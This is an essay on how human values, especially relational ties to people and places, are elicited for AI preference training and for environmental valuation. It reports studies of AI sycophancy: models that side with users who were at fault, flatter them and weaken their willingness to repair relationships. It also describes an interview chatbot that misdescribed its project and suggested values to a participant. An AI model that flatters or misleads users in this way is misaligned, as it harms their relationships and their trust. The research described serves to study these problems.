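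The four starting papers are landmark papers on learning from human feedback, so papers that cite them were likely to rely on preferences. The sample also ends before Anthropic published its longer constitution. The coders agreed only 53% of the time on whether an account of values was thin or thick, so those two percentages are little more than impressions. The finding about preferences is more reliable, because the coders agreed 86% of the time on whether a paper treated values as preferences or as principles. Still, a paper about a faster training method can reasonably leave values undefined, just as an economist can improve a survey's sampling without a theory of what rivers mean to people.

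### What the defenders can say

The best objection to Ghafouri and colleagues is that developers already have the statistical tools they need, since a model can learn that one annotator is lenient and another erratic, and adjust for both. Ghafouri and colleagues answer that a model should treat someone with no view differently from someone whose view depends on the wording, not just assign them different amounts of noise. This seems right, but it is a reason to collect better data as well as to use better models. Repeating a small share of the questions would be a cheap way to start.

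Defenders can also point out that many comparisons are about plain quality, such as whether code runs or an explanation is clear. Ghafouri and colleagues agree that people's preferences about such qualities are probably stable. Human comparisons may also matter less as developers rely more on other training methods, although these comparisons remain central to safety training and to adapting assistants to individual users.

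The remaining reply is that the method works well enough in practice. Flawed data need not produce a flawed assistant, particularly if the model has already learned something about what loyalty and home mean. Settling this requires examining how trained systems behave, rather than inspecting the annotators' answers.

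## Do trained AI systems in fact neglect these values?

Suppose Ana cancels a weekend away with Ben because she would rather work. They quarrel, and she asks an AI assistant whether she was wrong. An assistant that neglected relational values might tell her that she can always make new friends, or it might leave out Ben's side. If assistants gave such answers more often than human advisers do, that would be evidence of neglect, while bringing up Ben's side without prompting would be evidence against it. To attribute neglect to the training method, we would also need evidence that people who compare replies prefer the neglectful answers.

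An assistant's agreement with a user who has already mentioned the value is weaker evidence that it has learned that value. *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and Jirotka, 2026) argues that assistants trained on human ratings tend to mirror whatever view the user expresses. Its test was small, covering two models, but the problem matters to anyone designing a test. If an assistant agreed with a Yavapai teenager that land is not for sale, and then agreed with a dam engineer that everything has a price, neither answer would show that it had learned anything about land.

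### What the training data are about

*Value Imprint* (Obi, Pant and colleagues, 2024) examined training data. Five researchers read 6,501 items from a public Anthropic dataset of human preferences and labeled each with its main value, chosen from a list of seven.

| Value | Share of items |
|---|---|
| Information seeking | 37.0% |
| Wisdom and knowledge | 30.8% |
| Duty and accountability | 9.5% |
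| Civility and tolerance | 7.6% |
| Empathy and helpfulness | 6.1% |
| Well-being and peace | 5.9% |
| Justice, human and animal rights | 3.1% |

These percentages mostly reflect what people asked about, so they don't by themselves show neglect. Obi and colleagues included both the replies that annotators chose and the ones they rejected. If someone asks how to descale a kettle, both replies will count as information seeking, whichever one the annotator prefers. Using a single label also hides overlaps, since advice on finding a carer for an elderly father involves both information and duty.

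Obi and colleagues trained a classifier on their labels and ran it on two more datasets, where information and knowledge again ranked highest. But one of those datasets has only one answer to each instruction, so the pattern there can't have come from raters choosing between answers. To learn which values raters favor, we would need to know whether they choose considerate replies over inconsiderate ones in conversations about a friend or a father.

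Questions about relationships are also a small part of what people ask assistants. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) reports that about 6% of a million sampled conversations from March and April 2026 sought personal guidance, and 12% of those concerned relationships, or roughly 0.7% of the sample. A preference dataset that matched this use would also contain few examples about relationships. This scarcity, rather than the comparison method itself, probably makes a reward model depend more on what it learned about friendship before it was trained on comparisons.

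Audits of reward models show more directly what comparisons do. Christian and colleagues found that Gemma-based reward models favour words like "Love" more than Llama-based ones do. They also followed one model of each kind through training on the same set of about 77,000 comparisons. The Llama-based model came to score "marriages" and "families" higher, while the Gemma-based one came to score "choice" higher and "neighbors" lower. If comparisons generally lowered the scores of relationship words, both models should have moved in the same direction, but they moved towards each other for about the first third of training and then stopped, with a gap still between them. Scores for single words are weak evidence about whole replies, but these scores give no sign that training on comparisons reduces the weight a model gives to relationships.

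### Replies that people like

The best evidence of harm comes from research on sycophancy, the tendency of AI models to flatter users or agree with them too readily. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee et al., 2026) tested 11 models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had decided that all of these posters were in the wrong, but the models sided with them in 51% of cases on average.

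Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In the first two, participants imagined being the person at fault in a conflict and read a reply that either endorsed or criticised what they had done. In the third, they discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that did one or the other. The table compares people who received endorsement with those who received criticism.

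| Experiment | People | Belief that they were right | Willingness to repair the relationship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, reply in a warm or neutral tone | 804 | 62% higher | 28% lower |
| Imagined conflict, reply said to come from a person or an AI | 801 | 43% higher | 21% lower |
| Real conflict, live chat | 800 | 25% higher | 10% lower |

Neither the tone nor the supposed author of the reply significantly changed these effects. When participants wrote to the other person, 75% of those who had received criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received an endorsement. The flattering replies were also less likely to mention the other person's point of view.

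Yet participants rated the flattering replies 9% to 15% higher in quality and said they were more likely to come back for advice. If annotators share this preference, a reward model fitted to their choices will score flattery higher, and training on those scores will produce more of it. So ratings can reward a reply that damages a relationship. In Ana's case, she would rate the answer without any input from Ben.

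The experiments don't show that this is how the 11 models came to flatter people. Participants rated replies about their own conduct, whereas annotators usually judge replies to strangers and follow a company's guidelines, so annotators may be less susceptible to flattery. Participants also reported only what they intended to do. In the live chats, the researchers heard only one side of each story, and some people are right not to make up with someone who has treated them badly. Enjoying flattery also doesn't show that people care little about their friends. Ana may enjoy hearing that she was right and still care far more about Ben than about that enjoyment.

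The experiments also lacked a neutral reply, so flattery could have made people less willing to apologise, or criticism could have made them more willing. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) compared a flattering assistant with a neutral one in a study of 1,099 people. After one conversation about a conflict, the flattered group blamed the other person no more than the neutral group did and was no worse at seeing that person's perspective. The study didn't measure willingness to repair the relationship, so it doesn't refute the earlier result, but it suggests that some of the difference came from the criticism.

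Flattery may have a larger effect over time. In another experiment, the same researchers assigned 1,364 people to one of three assistants or to none. Those with an assistant discussed personal problems with it 12 times over three weeks. People with the flattering assistant rated their satisfaction with their real social lives at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 for those with the neutral one, though they spent no less time with other people. The difference is small, and the researchers had chosen topics on which uncritical support could do harm, such as ending a friendship. The lower satisfaction seems to have arisen because the flattered group felt almost as well understood by the chatbot as by the people they knew.

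Ibrahim and colleagues also let 500 people try unlabelled flattering, neutral and challenging assistants, and asked which they would most like to keep talking to. The flattering one got 54.6% of the votes. Those who chose it tended to say it understood them best, but were no more likely than the others to say it gave the most useful advice. Training on these votes alone would favour the flattering assistant, which left people slightly less content with their friends.

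### Newer models

The assistants in the three-week trial ran on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (Klem and Peters, 2026) tested more recent models with posts from the same Reddit forum, submitting each post through both the public chat website and the interface for software developers. The percentages combine four measures of sycophancy.

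| Model | Public website | Developer interface |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5.3 | 81.6% | 63.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 63.8% | 45.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 60.5% | 68.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 57.4% | 47.1% |

Almost all earlier studies used the developer interface, so they may have understated what the public encounters. But these rates probably overstate the harm, because three of the four measures count replies that validate the user's feelings, soften criticism or accept the user's account of events. A good friend might also validate Ana's feelings or soften criticism, for example by telling her that her frustration makes sense before telling her to ring Ben.

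The results on the fourth measure are harder to explain away. Klem and Peters gave each model the same conflict twice, once from each party's side, and counted how often it cleared both of them. DeepSeek's model did so in 82.3% of cases through the developer interface and 43% on the website. This measure is also imperfect because the models had to give one of two verdicts without explaining it and could not answer that both people had a point.

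Anthropic reports much lower rates for real conversations with Claude. It used an automatic grader to look for signs such as abandoning a position under pressure or praising an idea beyond its merits, and found sycophancy in 9% of conversations where people sought guidance. This is the main evidence against widespread neglect. It comes from ordinary use, whereas the Reddit researchers deliberately picked people who were in the wrong. However, Anthropic was assessing its own product, and the grader was a Claude model.

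Claude was sycophantic in 25% of conversations about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality, the highest rates among the nine domains. These two domains are probably the closest to relational and identity-constituting values. The high rate for relationships may be partly because people push back more on that topic, in 21% of conversations compared with 15% in other domains. Across all domains, Claude was sycophantic in 18% of conversations where people pushed back and 9% of those where they didn't. The other three quarters of conversations about relationships weren't sycophantic, but they didn't necessarily contain good advice.

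Anthropic then tried to fix the problem through training. It wrote fictional requests for relationship advice based on the ways people push back, had Claude write two replies to each, and had another copy of Claude grade them against the company's constitution. The next model, Claude Opus 4.7, was sycophantic about half as often as Opus 4.6 when continuing real relationship conversations that had already gone wrong. Other things also changed between the models, so Anthropic doesn't credit the whole improvement to this training.

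Hatgis-Kessell, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Social Sycophancy via Pluralistic Preference Optimization*, offer a better test of whether comparison itself is at fault. Their method keeps the comparisons but changes whose approval decides them:

1. A model reads a request for advice and lists the other people whom the user's actions would affect.
2. It writes several replies, some of them from those people's points of view.
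3. A frozen copy of the model plays the user and each of the others, and decides whether each would accept or veto a reply.
4. A reply that everyone accepts counts as better than one that anyone vetoes, and the researchers train the model on these pairs with a variant of DPO.

Four fairly small open models were trained in this way. Before training, they cleared 75.0% of the posters whom the Reddit forum had found at fault, and afterwards 34.1%. The share of conflicts in which they cleared both parties fell from 62.9% to 26.6%. A model that simply criticised everyone would also improve on these two measures. But blanket criticism would not explain the improvement on general requests for advice, where the aim was to endorse people's actions as often as human advisers do. There, the average gap between models and humans shrank from 17.8 to 8.0 percentage points.

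Much of the flattery therefore seems to come from consulting only the user. Both fixes still train a model on judgements of its replies, and Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues use the same kind of pairs as ordinary preference training. This is good news for preference-based methods, but the people who cast the vetoes were simulated. A simulated Ben can object to a cancelled weekend, but it knows nothing of the twenty years before unless Ana mentions them. The simulated people also judged only whether a reply endorsed or criticised the user, not whether it showed an understanding of the friendship, so an assistant could apportion blame fairly and still treat Ben as replaceable.

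These studies are about quarrels and personal advice, mostly among Americans, and none of them tests how a model treats a people's tie to its land. A river valuation survey is closer to the subject of place, although it was not designed to look for relational values.

### A yes at every price

Alexander and Kling gave six models the survey about water quality in the Mississippi, Ohio and Tennessee basins. Each model had to advise a household of four on whether to vote for a clean-up plan that would cost the household between $20 and $3,000 a year in taxes for five years. The plans covered the household's own watershed, one elsewhere, or the whole region. The researchers asked each model every question ten times.

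In the first round, Claude Haiku 4.5 voted yes all 600 times. It recommended that a household earning $75,000 a year accept even the highest tax, $3,000 a year for five years, or $15,000 in total. GPT-4o mini still voted yes 87% of the time at that price. If a person voted this way, it might suggest that they thought clean water was worth any amount of money.

But Haiku did put a limit on what clean water was worth when asked for the highest tax a household should accept. Its median answers ranged from $575 to $1,650, depending on the plan, even though the household in that version earned $100,000. This is inconsistent with a commitment to the river at any cost, since Haiku had recommended that a poorer family pay $3,000. Haiku's votes also didn't differ between the family's own watershed and one elsewhere, though we would expect them to if they reflected a relationship with a particular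 place. A model biased towards agreeing with proposals would vote the same way. So would a model biased towards the second option, because the prompt always listed "No" before "Yes". Alexander and Kling plan to swap the order to check.

Two other models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o, gave answers that look more like attachment to a home river. Their votes depended on cost when the water was elsewhere, but they voted yes almost regardless of cost when it was the household's own. These answers are as ambiguous as the human ones, though, and neither model has a home river.

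*Mind the Gap* (Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2026) asked 24 models which of two values mattered more, such as truthfulness or privacy. When the models could also answer "equal" or "depends", they did so in 48% to 100% of comparisons. A forced choice would have turned all of those answers into a ranking, which is another reason to be careful with forced answers. The result is also weak evidence against the fear that training on a single score makes a model rank everything, because these models often declined to rank when they had the option. The evidence is weak because "depends" is an easy answer to a question about values in the abstract.

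The two newest models in the water survey, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra, did much better on the economists' criteria. Their support fell as the tax rose, and they passed every test the researchers could score, including versions of the scope test used on people. They valued bigger improvements at least as highly as smaller ones, nearby water more than distant water, and the whole region at least as highly as the one watershed within it.

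Passing the tests doesn't show that a model's answers are right, because a crude rule could pass too. Suppose a model always advised households to pay up to 2% of their income for their own watershed, 1% for one elsewhere and 2.5% for the whole region, with a little more for cleaner water. For a family earning $75,000, the limits would be $1,500, $750 and $1,875. These figures vary with income, distance and area as economists expect, even though the model hasn't weighed anything about the river. Alexander and Kling acknowledge that their tests can't distinguish such a rule from real deliberation.

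The amounts are also doubtful. For a household on $75,000, Sonnet 5's amounts averaged about four times those of the people who took the original survey, and Terra's about six times. When income rose by 10%, the models' amounts rose by roughly 10% to 22%, whereas people's usually rise by much less. A family that followed the models' advice could vote for a tax several times higher than most similar families would choose, though the human averages aren't a correct answer either.

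For relational values, rewarding coherence may even be a mistake. The human respondents valued the whole region no more than their own watershed, perhaps because they were attached to a home river. A model that took such an attachment into account when advising a family could fail the test about area. Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o did fail it in five of eight comparisons, though nothing suggests a good reason for those failures. The models were given the household's size and income, but not whether the family had fished that river for three generations or moved there last spring, and they had to end with a yes or no.

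## How else can people be asked what a place or a relationship means to them?

Researchers can learn what a river means to a family that has fished it for three generations only if they ask. Environmental researchers have developed many ways of asking that don't produce a price. In the *Summary for policymakers* of the IPBES assessment of nature's values, Pascual, Balvanera and colleagues (2022) count more than 50 methods and sort them into four families by where the information comes from.

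- Nature-based methods measure nature itself, for instance by mapping which wetlands hold back floods.
- Statement-based methods ask people, whether in a survey, an interview or a group. Contingent valuation belongs here.
- Behaviour-based methods observe what people do, such as how much more they pay for a house near a park.
- Integrated methods combine several kinds of information, often to compare policy options.

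Of the 1,163 studies from 2010 to 2020 that the assessment examined in detail, 68% used nature-based methods. According to a copy of the IPBES press release on Capacity4dev, a European Commission website, 74% of valuation studies focused on instrumental values, 20% on intrinsic values and 6% on relational ones. So although researchers have plenty of ways to ask people about relationships, they seldom use them.

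### Long conversations

For *A protocol for eliciting nonmaterial values through a cultural ecosystem services frame* (2015), Gould, Klain and colleagues interviewed 30 people about the forests of Kona, Hawaii, and 30 about a stretch of coast in British Columbia. The interviews lasted one to four hours. They started with what people did in the place, such as hunting or collecting plants, and moved on to heritage, identity, spirituality and future generations. The interviewers avoided the term "ecosystem services" because it describes nature as a provider and people as recipients, which leaves out some relationships.

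One question was whether people who wanted something from the forest or the sea for an occasion would collect it themselves or buy it in a shop, and why. Suppose a woman wants ferns for her daughter's wedding. Ferns from a shop will do unless she wants to pick them where her grandmother did. The question tests whether the forest is replaceable to her without suggesting that it's for sale, so it avoids the insult in the billionaire's offer to buy a friendship. Her reasons are essential, though, because she might prefer to pick ferns just because they're free.

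Open questions can also bring up topics the researchers hadn't thought to ask about. *The forest has a story* (Gould, Ardoin and colleagues, 2014) reports that people in Kona talked about the legacy of colonialism, access to the land, and relations between ethnic groups, none of which were in the prompts.

Some researchers ask even less directly. For *Potential for cascading impacts of environmental change and policy on indigenous culture*, interviewers spoke with 24 people descended from Ngātiwai, a Māori tribe in northern New Zealand. They began with broad questions, such as why the islands off the coast were important, and let people take the conversation where they liked. They didn't ask about the specific values they later reported, so they were less likely to suggest answers. But this approach gives researchers more influence afterwards, when they decide which values a story expresses.

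Satterfield, in *In Search of Value Literacy*, argues that direct questions in a neutral tone are a poor way to ask about ethical values. When Satterfield used stories, images and morally charged tasks instead, people expressed a wider range of values unrelated to cost or usefulness. *Narrative valuation in a policy judgment context* (2000), an earlier experiment by Satterfield, Paul Slovic and Robin Gregory that presented a policy decision within a story, offers some evidence against the objection that the stories supplied those values. According to OnFiction's *Narrative and understanding* (2014), the story in that experiment didn't change how important each value was to people, but it made them more aware of the values at stake and better at using that information.

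The main weakness of interviews is that they involve too few people to generalise from. Gould and colleagues chose people to cover a range of backgrounds, not to match the population. First Nations people made up 7% of the interviewees in British Columbia but 23.4% of local residents, while in Kona, part-Hawaiians made up 43% of interviewees and 25% of residents. The Ngātiwai interviewees had an average age of 66, and 18 of the 24 were men. Such interviews can establish that a value exists and what it consists of, but not how many people hold it. A planner choosing between two sites would also have only transcripts to compare.

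### Marking a map

Maps are easier for planners to use. In the same interviews, Gould and colleagues asked people to mark the areas that mattered to them for nonmaterial reasons and give each one a weight. In British Columbia they did this on nautical charts, for a government deciding which activities to allow where. Unlike a price for the whole coast, a map can show that a particular bay is the wrong place for a fish farm.

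Some values have no particular location, so people may not show them on a map. *Balancing landscape values and tourism choices* (2025) used participatory mapping in a protected area and also let people answer in their own words. Some locals did not prioritise relational values on the map but emphasised them in their written answers. Whanganui Iwi might have the same difficulty, since they regard their river as an indivisible whole and would have to mark which bends matter most. If developers then treat the unmarked stretches as free to build on, the map could do harm that a bad price estimate would not.

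### Sorting statements

Researchers use Q methodology, which the psychologist William Stephenson introduced in 1935, to find shared points of view. They collect statements about an issue, usually a few dozen, and print each on a card. Each participant arranges the cards on a scale from strongest disagreement to strongest agreement, with a fixed number of places at each point. The researchers then measure how similar people's arrangements are.

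Suppose a town is considering a marina on its beach. Three residents, Mara, Tom and Joan, each sort seven cards into a grid with one place at 2, two at 1, one at 0, two at −1 and one at −2.

| Statement | Mara | Tom | Joan |
|---|---|---|---|
| My family belongs to this beach | 2 | 1 | −2 |
| Looking after the beach is our job | 1 | 2 | −1 |
| The birds have a right to be here | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| I come here for the exercise | 0 | 1 | 0 |
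| The marina would bring jobs | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Rare species matter more than memories | −1 | −1 | 2 |
| Another beach would do just as well | −2 | −2 | 1 |

To compare two people, we multiply their scores for each statement and add up the results. For Mara and Tom this gives 2 + 2 + 0 + 0 + 1 + 1 + 4 = 10. We then divide by 12, the total we get when we compare anyone's sort with itself. The correlation between Mara and Tom is therefore 10/12, or 0.83, where 1 means identical sorts and −1 means opposite ones. Joan's correlation with each of them is −7/12, or −0.58. With more people, researchers use factor analysis to find groups of people with similar sorts.

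All three might vote against the marina and even offer the same amount to stop it. The sorts show that Joan would be satisfied if the birds had another beach, whereas Mara and Tom would not. But this difference appears only because someone wrote a card about other beaches. The fixed grid also makes everyone rank every card, so a person who can't rank family above duty has to do it anyway. Because Q studies usually involve a few dozen hand-picked people, they show which points of view exist but not how common each is.

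### Agreeing on a price

In deliberative monetary valuation, people still name a price, but they first discuss the issue in a group. *Deliberative Monetary Valuation (DMV) in Practice* explains that people may have no existing preferences about most complex environmental problems, and often know little about them, so researchers hope discussion will help them form a considered view.

In *The impact of information, value-deliberation and group-based decision-making* (Kenter, Jobstvogt and colleagues, 2016), British divers and sea anglers completed an online survey about how much they would give, as a one-time donation, to protect each of several hypothetical marine sites. Some then attended four-hour workshops, where they discussed marine life and government plans for about 40 minutes and named an amount individually and then as a group. Next they told one another stories about places that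 mattered to them, picked their five most important values from a printed list, and discussed how these related to the sea. Then they named amounts again.

| Stage | Individual amount | Group amount |
|---|---|---|
| Online survey | £8.86 | |
| After discussing information | £9.22 | £5.72 |
| After stories and values | £7.28 | £4.30 |

The stories contained much that was missing from the donation amounts. One diver, an atheist, compared a reef lit up by anemones to a cathedral and had come out of the water crying. An angler had taken boys fishing, including a 17-year-old who had been to the beach only twice in his life. Yet the average donation fell after people had talked about what the sea meant to them.

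The sums probably fell partly because the question changed. Individuals said what they would give, but groups decided what would be a fair donation to ask of divers and anglers in general, some of whom have little money. Everyone also went through the stages in the same order, so the study can't separate the effect of the stories from the effect of being asked again. A smaller sum therefore doesn't mean that people had come to care less.

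Kenter and colleagues found some evidence that the group amounts were more meaningful. They asked people how far they agreed with 14 statements about the sites they visited, including "These sites feel almost like a part of me". People who agreed more strongly voted for larger amounts in the group stages, but did not offer significantly more on their own. Most participants also thought decision-makers should use values from the workshops rather than the survey. However, of the 95 people who took part in both phases, the analysis excluded 43 for protesting at one or more stages, which left a small sample of 52.

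Researchers disagree about whether discussion reduces protests. In *Reducing protest responses by deliberative monetary valuation*, Szabó (2011) found that 13% of people protested after a group discussion, compared with 29% in an ordinary survey on the same topic. More people offered money, but they didn't offer larger sums. In the British workshops, however, the share of people who said the money should come from elsewhere, such as taxes, rose from 15% in the survey to 26% after the first discussion, then fell to 22% after the second. Kenter and colleagues suggest that people had had more time to think about the question, that a presentation on the policy had put some anglers off, and that a few vocal protesters may have encouraged others.

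Neither result shows whether discussion improved the answers. Fewer protests could mean that people understood the question better or that they gave in to the group. Atkinson, Morse-Jones and colleagues (2012), in *'When to take "no" for an answer'*, tested a blunter approach, adding text to surveys to talk people out of protesting. People in a group can at least argue back, but the purpose of the meeting is still to agree on a price, even if some of them believe the place should not have one.

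Clive Spash, who co-wrote the study of Crannoch Wood, wrote in *Deliberative monetary valuation (DMV)* that small groups might make valuation a "transformative and moralising experience", but complained that nobody had made clear what the resulting values were for. A fair price agreed by a group is partly a judgement about justice, so it makes little sense to add such prices together as if they were consumers' private benefits. Bunse, Rendon and Luque, in *What can deliberative approaches bring to the monetary valuation of ecosystem services*, nevertheless found that most applications of the method mainly aimed to improve prices within conventional economics.

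### Juries without a price

A citizens' jury does not have to put a price on anything. *The potentials and limitations of deliberative methods* (Kelemen and Saarikoski, 2015) lists juries, focus groups and consensus conferences among the many tools for deliberative valuation. Organisers typically recruit one to two dozen members of the public, who question expert witnesses and one another for several days and then recommend what the authorities should do. Jurors speak as citizens about what is right for the community, and they give reasons that others can challenge.

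In 2000, twelve residents of Far North Queensland sat on a four-day jury to consider the future of the Bloomfield Track, a controversial road through the Daintree rainforest. Simon Niemeyer had the jurors sort statements by Q methodology and rank the options before and after deliberating (*Deliberation in the Wilderness*, 2004). Support moved towards closing the road. Niemeyer argued that the jurors had cared about the forest from the start, but that slogans about the road had kept this concern from shaping their choices.

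Twelve people can't represent a region statistically, and confident speakers can sway a small group. Pascual and colleagues warn that the results of deliberation depend on who takes part and how much power each participant has. Identity-constituting values raise a further problem that better sampling would not solve. A randomly drawn jury deciding on the Orme Dam would almost certainly have included nobody from Fort McDowell, where about 400 of Arizona's more than two million people lived. The Yavapai could have testified, but jurors from elsewhere would have decided how much weight to give their testimony.

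### Finding values or planting them

If people form their values while they talk, the organisers may influence those values. Before telling their stories, participants in the British workshops received a sheet of possible experiences, which included feeling that places were "part of your personal identity" and "feeling free". One angler then described a winter night on a beach with a seal and two foxes, and added, "These places become part of your identity. They make me feel free." He may well have felt this for years, but he was also repeating the sheet almost word for word.

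People's ratings of some general life values also changed. On a scale from −1 to 8, the average importance of wealth, authority and influence fell from 2.86 before the workshops to 2.25 afterwards. Ratings of altruistic values, such as equality and a world at peace, fell from 4.85 to 4.46, while ratings of environmental values did not change significantly. Psychologists usually regard such values as fairly stable principles that guide a person's life, so a real shift in one afternoon would be surprising. More likely, people answered differently because of the company they were in or what they had just been discussing.

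In *Valuing Environmental Resources* (1993), Robin Gregory, Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic accepted that researchers help to create the values they measure. They argued that people rarely have a ready-made value for something like a wetland, and that a price survey also makes them construct one, but quickly and with little help. They thought researchers should work like architects, who help to build something sound, rather than archaeologists, who uncover what is already there.

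This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that surveys are neutral and only discussion is suspect. It is less convincing for a relationship that existed long before the researcher arrived, such as the Ngātiwai elders' ties to the islands, even if the elders found new words for those ties in an interview. To test whether a discussion revealed a value or created it, researchers could give different groups different prompts and ask people again months later. A value that appears only when the prompt mentions it, or that has disappeared when people are asked again, probably came from the workshop.

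### Putting a number on a relationship

*Quantifying relational values – why not?* (Christopher Schulz and Julia Martin-Ortega, 2018) argues that researchers can measure relational values with quantitative methods, though critics of monetary valuation often assume that these values have to be described in words rather than numbers. Quantitative methods let researchers survey thousands of people instead of 30, compare one community with another, and check whether an impression from interviews holds more widely.

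*Who Cares about Forests and Why*, a study in the Brazilian Amazon, measured what it calls the non-material value of forests with six statements, each rated from 1 to 5. The average total was 23.8 out of 30, compared with 24.3 for material value, measured the same way. Massenberg also used ratings in the Oder Delta survey. Before choosing between landscapes, respondents compared themselves with short portraits of people with different values. This was meant to remind them of their own guiding values.

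A high rating shows how strongly someone agrees, but not what they would accept in exchange. Suppose Mara and her cousin both give the top score to "This beach is part of who I am". The cousin would miss the beach but would accept the marina if the town got a clinic. Mara would not accept the marina in exchange for anything. Their identical scores don't show this difference, which is what a planner most needs to know.

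The problem is the scale's questions, though, not the use of numbers. In a survey, researchers could ask Mara and her cousin whether another beach would do, whether any compensation would be acceptable, and who would have the right to agree to it. They could then report that, say, 30% of residents would accept no substitute. The research on protected values suggests that some of those people would be exaggerating, so the survey should also give them harder cases. Schulz and Martin-Ortega are therefore right that relational values can be counted, as long as nobody assumes that people with strong feelings would refuse a trade or that people with mild feelings would agree to one.

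### Comparing options without a price

Gregory, Lichtenstein and Slovic wanted to replace single price questions, such as how much a beach is worth, with a method from decision analysis. An analyst helps people list all the criteria that matter in the decision, score each option on each criterion, and decide how much weight to give each one. This is called multi-criteria analysis. Structured decision-making uses similar steps to help groups invent and compare options.

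Suppose the town could build its marina on the beach or at the old docks. Residents and experts score each site from 0 to 100 on three criteria and weight jobs at 0.5, savings at 0.3 and ties to the beach at 0.2.

| Option | Jobs | Savings | Ties to the beach | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marina on the beach | 90 | 80 | 0 | 69 |
| Marina at the docks | 60 | 40 | 100 | 62 |

The beach site wins. If the weights were 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4 instead, the docks would win by 72 to 52. Unlike a price, the table shows the disagreement, because Mara can see that the result depends on the weights and can argue about them. It may also prompt someone to suggest a third site.

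But the weighted total still lets a gain on one value make up for a loss on any other. Under the first set of weights, 40 extra points for jobs make up for losing every tie to the beach, since 40 × 0.5 and 100 × 0.2 both come to 20. Someone who rejects that exchange can ask for a higher weight on ties to the beach, but any weight still sets a rate at which they can be exchanged for jobs.

Pascual, Balvanera and colleagues (2023), in *Diverse values of nature for sustainability*, conclude that neither cost-benefit analysis nor multi-criteria analysis can handle values that have no common measure. They recommend treating such values "in parallel", so that decision-makers consider each on its own terms and give reasons for their priorities. For example, the town could rule out any site that would sever people's ties to the beach unless those people agreed, and use weights only to compare the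 remaining sites. According to the 2022 assessment, less than 1% of valuation studies kept values separate in this way.

Pascual and colleagues' example of a better process is the restoration of Chilika Lagoon in India, which had deteriorated because of fish farming and building. A dedicated authority oversaw the restoration and monitored water flow, fish diversity, and incomes and their distribution, as well as the veneration of religious sites and the relationship between fishers and the lagoon's dolphins. Chilika later came off the international list of wetlands at risk, the only wetland in Asia to do so. We can't tell from one success how much the broader set of values contributed, since the lagoon also benefited from having its own authority.

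### Who uses the results

Fewer than 5% of published valuation studies report that anyone used their results in a decision, and Pascual and colleagues found that this share had not risen in three decades. Actual use is probably more common, because researchers often publish before the authorities decide and may never write about whether their results were used. Still, a study that took four hours of each participant's time may have no effect on any decision.

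Pascual and colleagues attribute the low uptake to doubts about reliability, a lack of money and staff, and results that arrive too late or concern the wrong jurisdiction. Powerful groups can also ignore a study or choose a method that favours them. Reports of use were no more common in published economic studies than in the others, even though a price fits easily into a budget. There is therefore little evidence that expressing a relationship's value in money makes officials more likely to consider it.

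## Have other ways of eliciting values worked for AI?

A chatbot can interview thousands of people, too many for a human interviewer who spends up to four hours with each. *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman, 2024) introduces a chatbot-based method called Moral Graph Elicitation, which the Meaning Alignment Institute, a research group, developed with a grant from OpenAI. The chatbot asks people what an assistant should take into account when it replies, rather than which of two replies is better.

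### What a person pays attention to

Klingefjord and colleagues borrow Charles Taylor's definition of values as criteria people use in choosing that are not merely instrumental. To adapt their example, suppose Ana is picking a restaurant for dinner with Ben. She wants one that is open, which matters only as a means, and quiet enough for a proper talk. Only the second criterion counts as a value, because the closeness of such a talk is part of what she cares about.

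In the trial, the chatbot, which ran on GPT-4, asked people how ChatGPT should answer one of three contentious requests. These involved a Christian girl considering an abortion, a parent whose ten-year-old wouldn't do his homework, and someone who wanted to know what weapons the rioters of 6 January 2021 had used. If a participant answered with a rule or a slogan, the chatbot could ask what good thing the rule protected, or ask for a story from the participant's own life or about someone they admired. It kept returning to what they had paid attention to when making a choice. It then wrote a "values card" with a title, an instruction to ChatGPT and a short list of things to attend to.

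One woman first said that the girl should do what Jesus would want, and that an abortion would be murder. The chatbot asked about a hard decision she had faced herself. She said that in college she had thought she was pregnant and would have had an abortion, because she was more concerned about herself. She said her faith had since matured and she had changed her mind. She remembered how scared she had been, and said she now thought about how others would feel. She added that the Bible tells Christians what to do when they don't know.

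The chatbot called her card "Religious Adherence". According to the card, ChatGPT should help users adhere to their religious beliefs, and should attend to situations where those beliefs guide decisions, feelings of "loyalty and blessing", actions that fit the beliefs, and the consequences of not adhering to them.

She said this was exactly right, as long as the user was a Christian. She said that encouraging a Muslim or a Buddhist to follow their own faith would violate hers. The chatbot replied that the card was specific to her and wouldn't guide conversations with all users, but she still said no. When the chatbot repeated this, she answered "Yes but only with fellow Christians". It then thanked her for submitting her value, but the printed card does not contain her condition.

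The interview brought out much more than a choice between two replies could have, including how her faith had changed her and why she would now decide differently. But she said she valued a relationship with one particular God, whom no other could replace. The card refers to "the user's religious beliefs", whatever they are, so it treats that relationship as interchangeable with any other religious belief.

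A developer has good reason to overrule her, since an assistant that serves everyone shouldn't help only Christians practise their religion. But the chatbot won her agreement by misdescribing the project. The Meaning Alignment Institute's *OpenAI x DFT* (2023), the first report on the trial, gives the goal as a single model for people of all ideologies and cultures.

### Whose words are on the card?

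The card includes loyalty and blessing, which the woman had not mentioned, and leaves out her fear and her concern for others. The chatbot also asked whether consulting the Bible made her feel more confident in her decisions and more aligned with her values. She agreed in almost the same words, much as the British angler had repeated the phrases on his information sheet. One transcript can't show how often this happens, and she had a chance to object, but it supports the worry that a model can suggest answers to people and credit them with values they didn't express.

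Some participants approved a card that the system had first written for someone else. Before showing anyone a new card, the system searched for similar ones and used a language model to judge whether any expressed the same value. If one did, the participant saw the existing card instead. Klingefjord and colleagues report that 95% felt well represented by these merged cards. However, people find it easier to agree with a well-written description of themselves than to notice what it leaves out.

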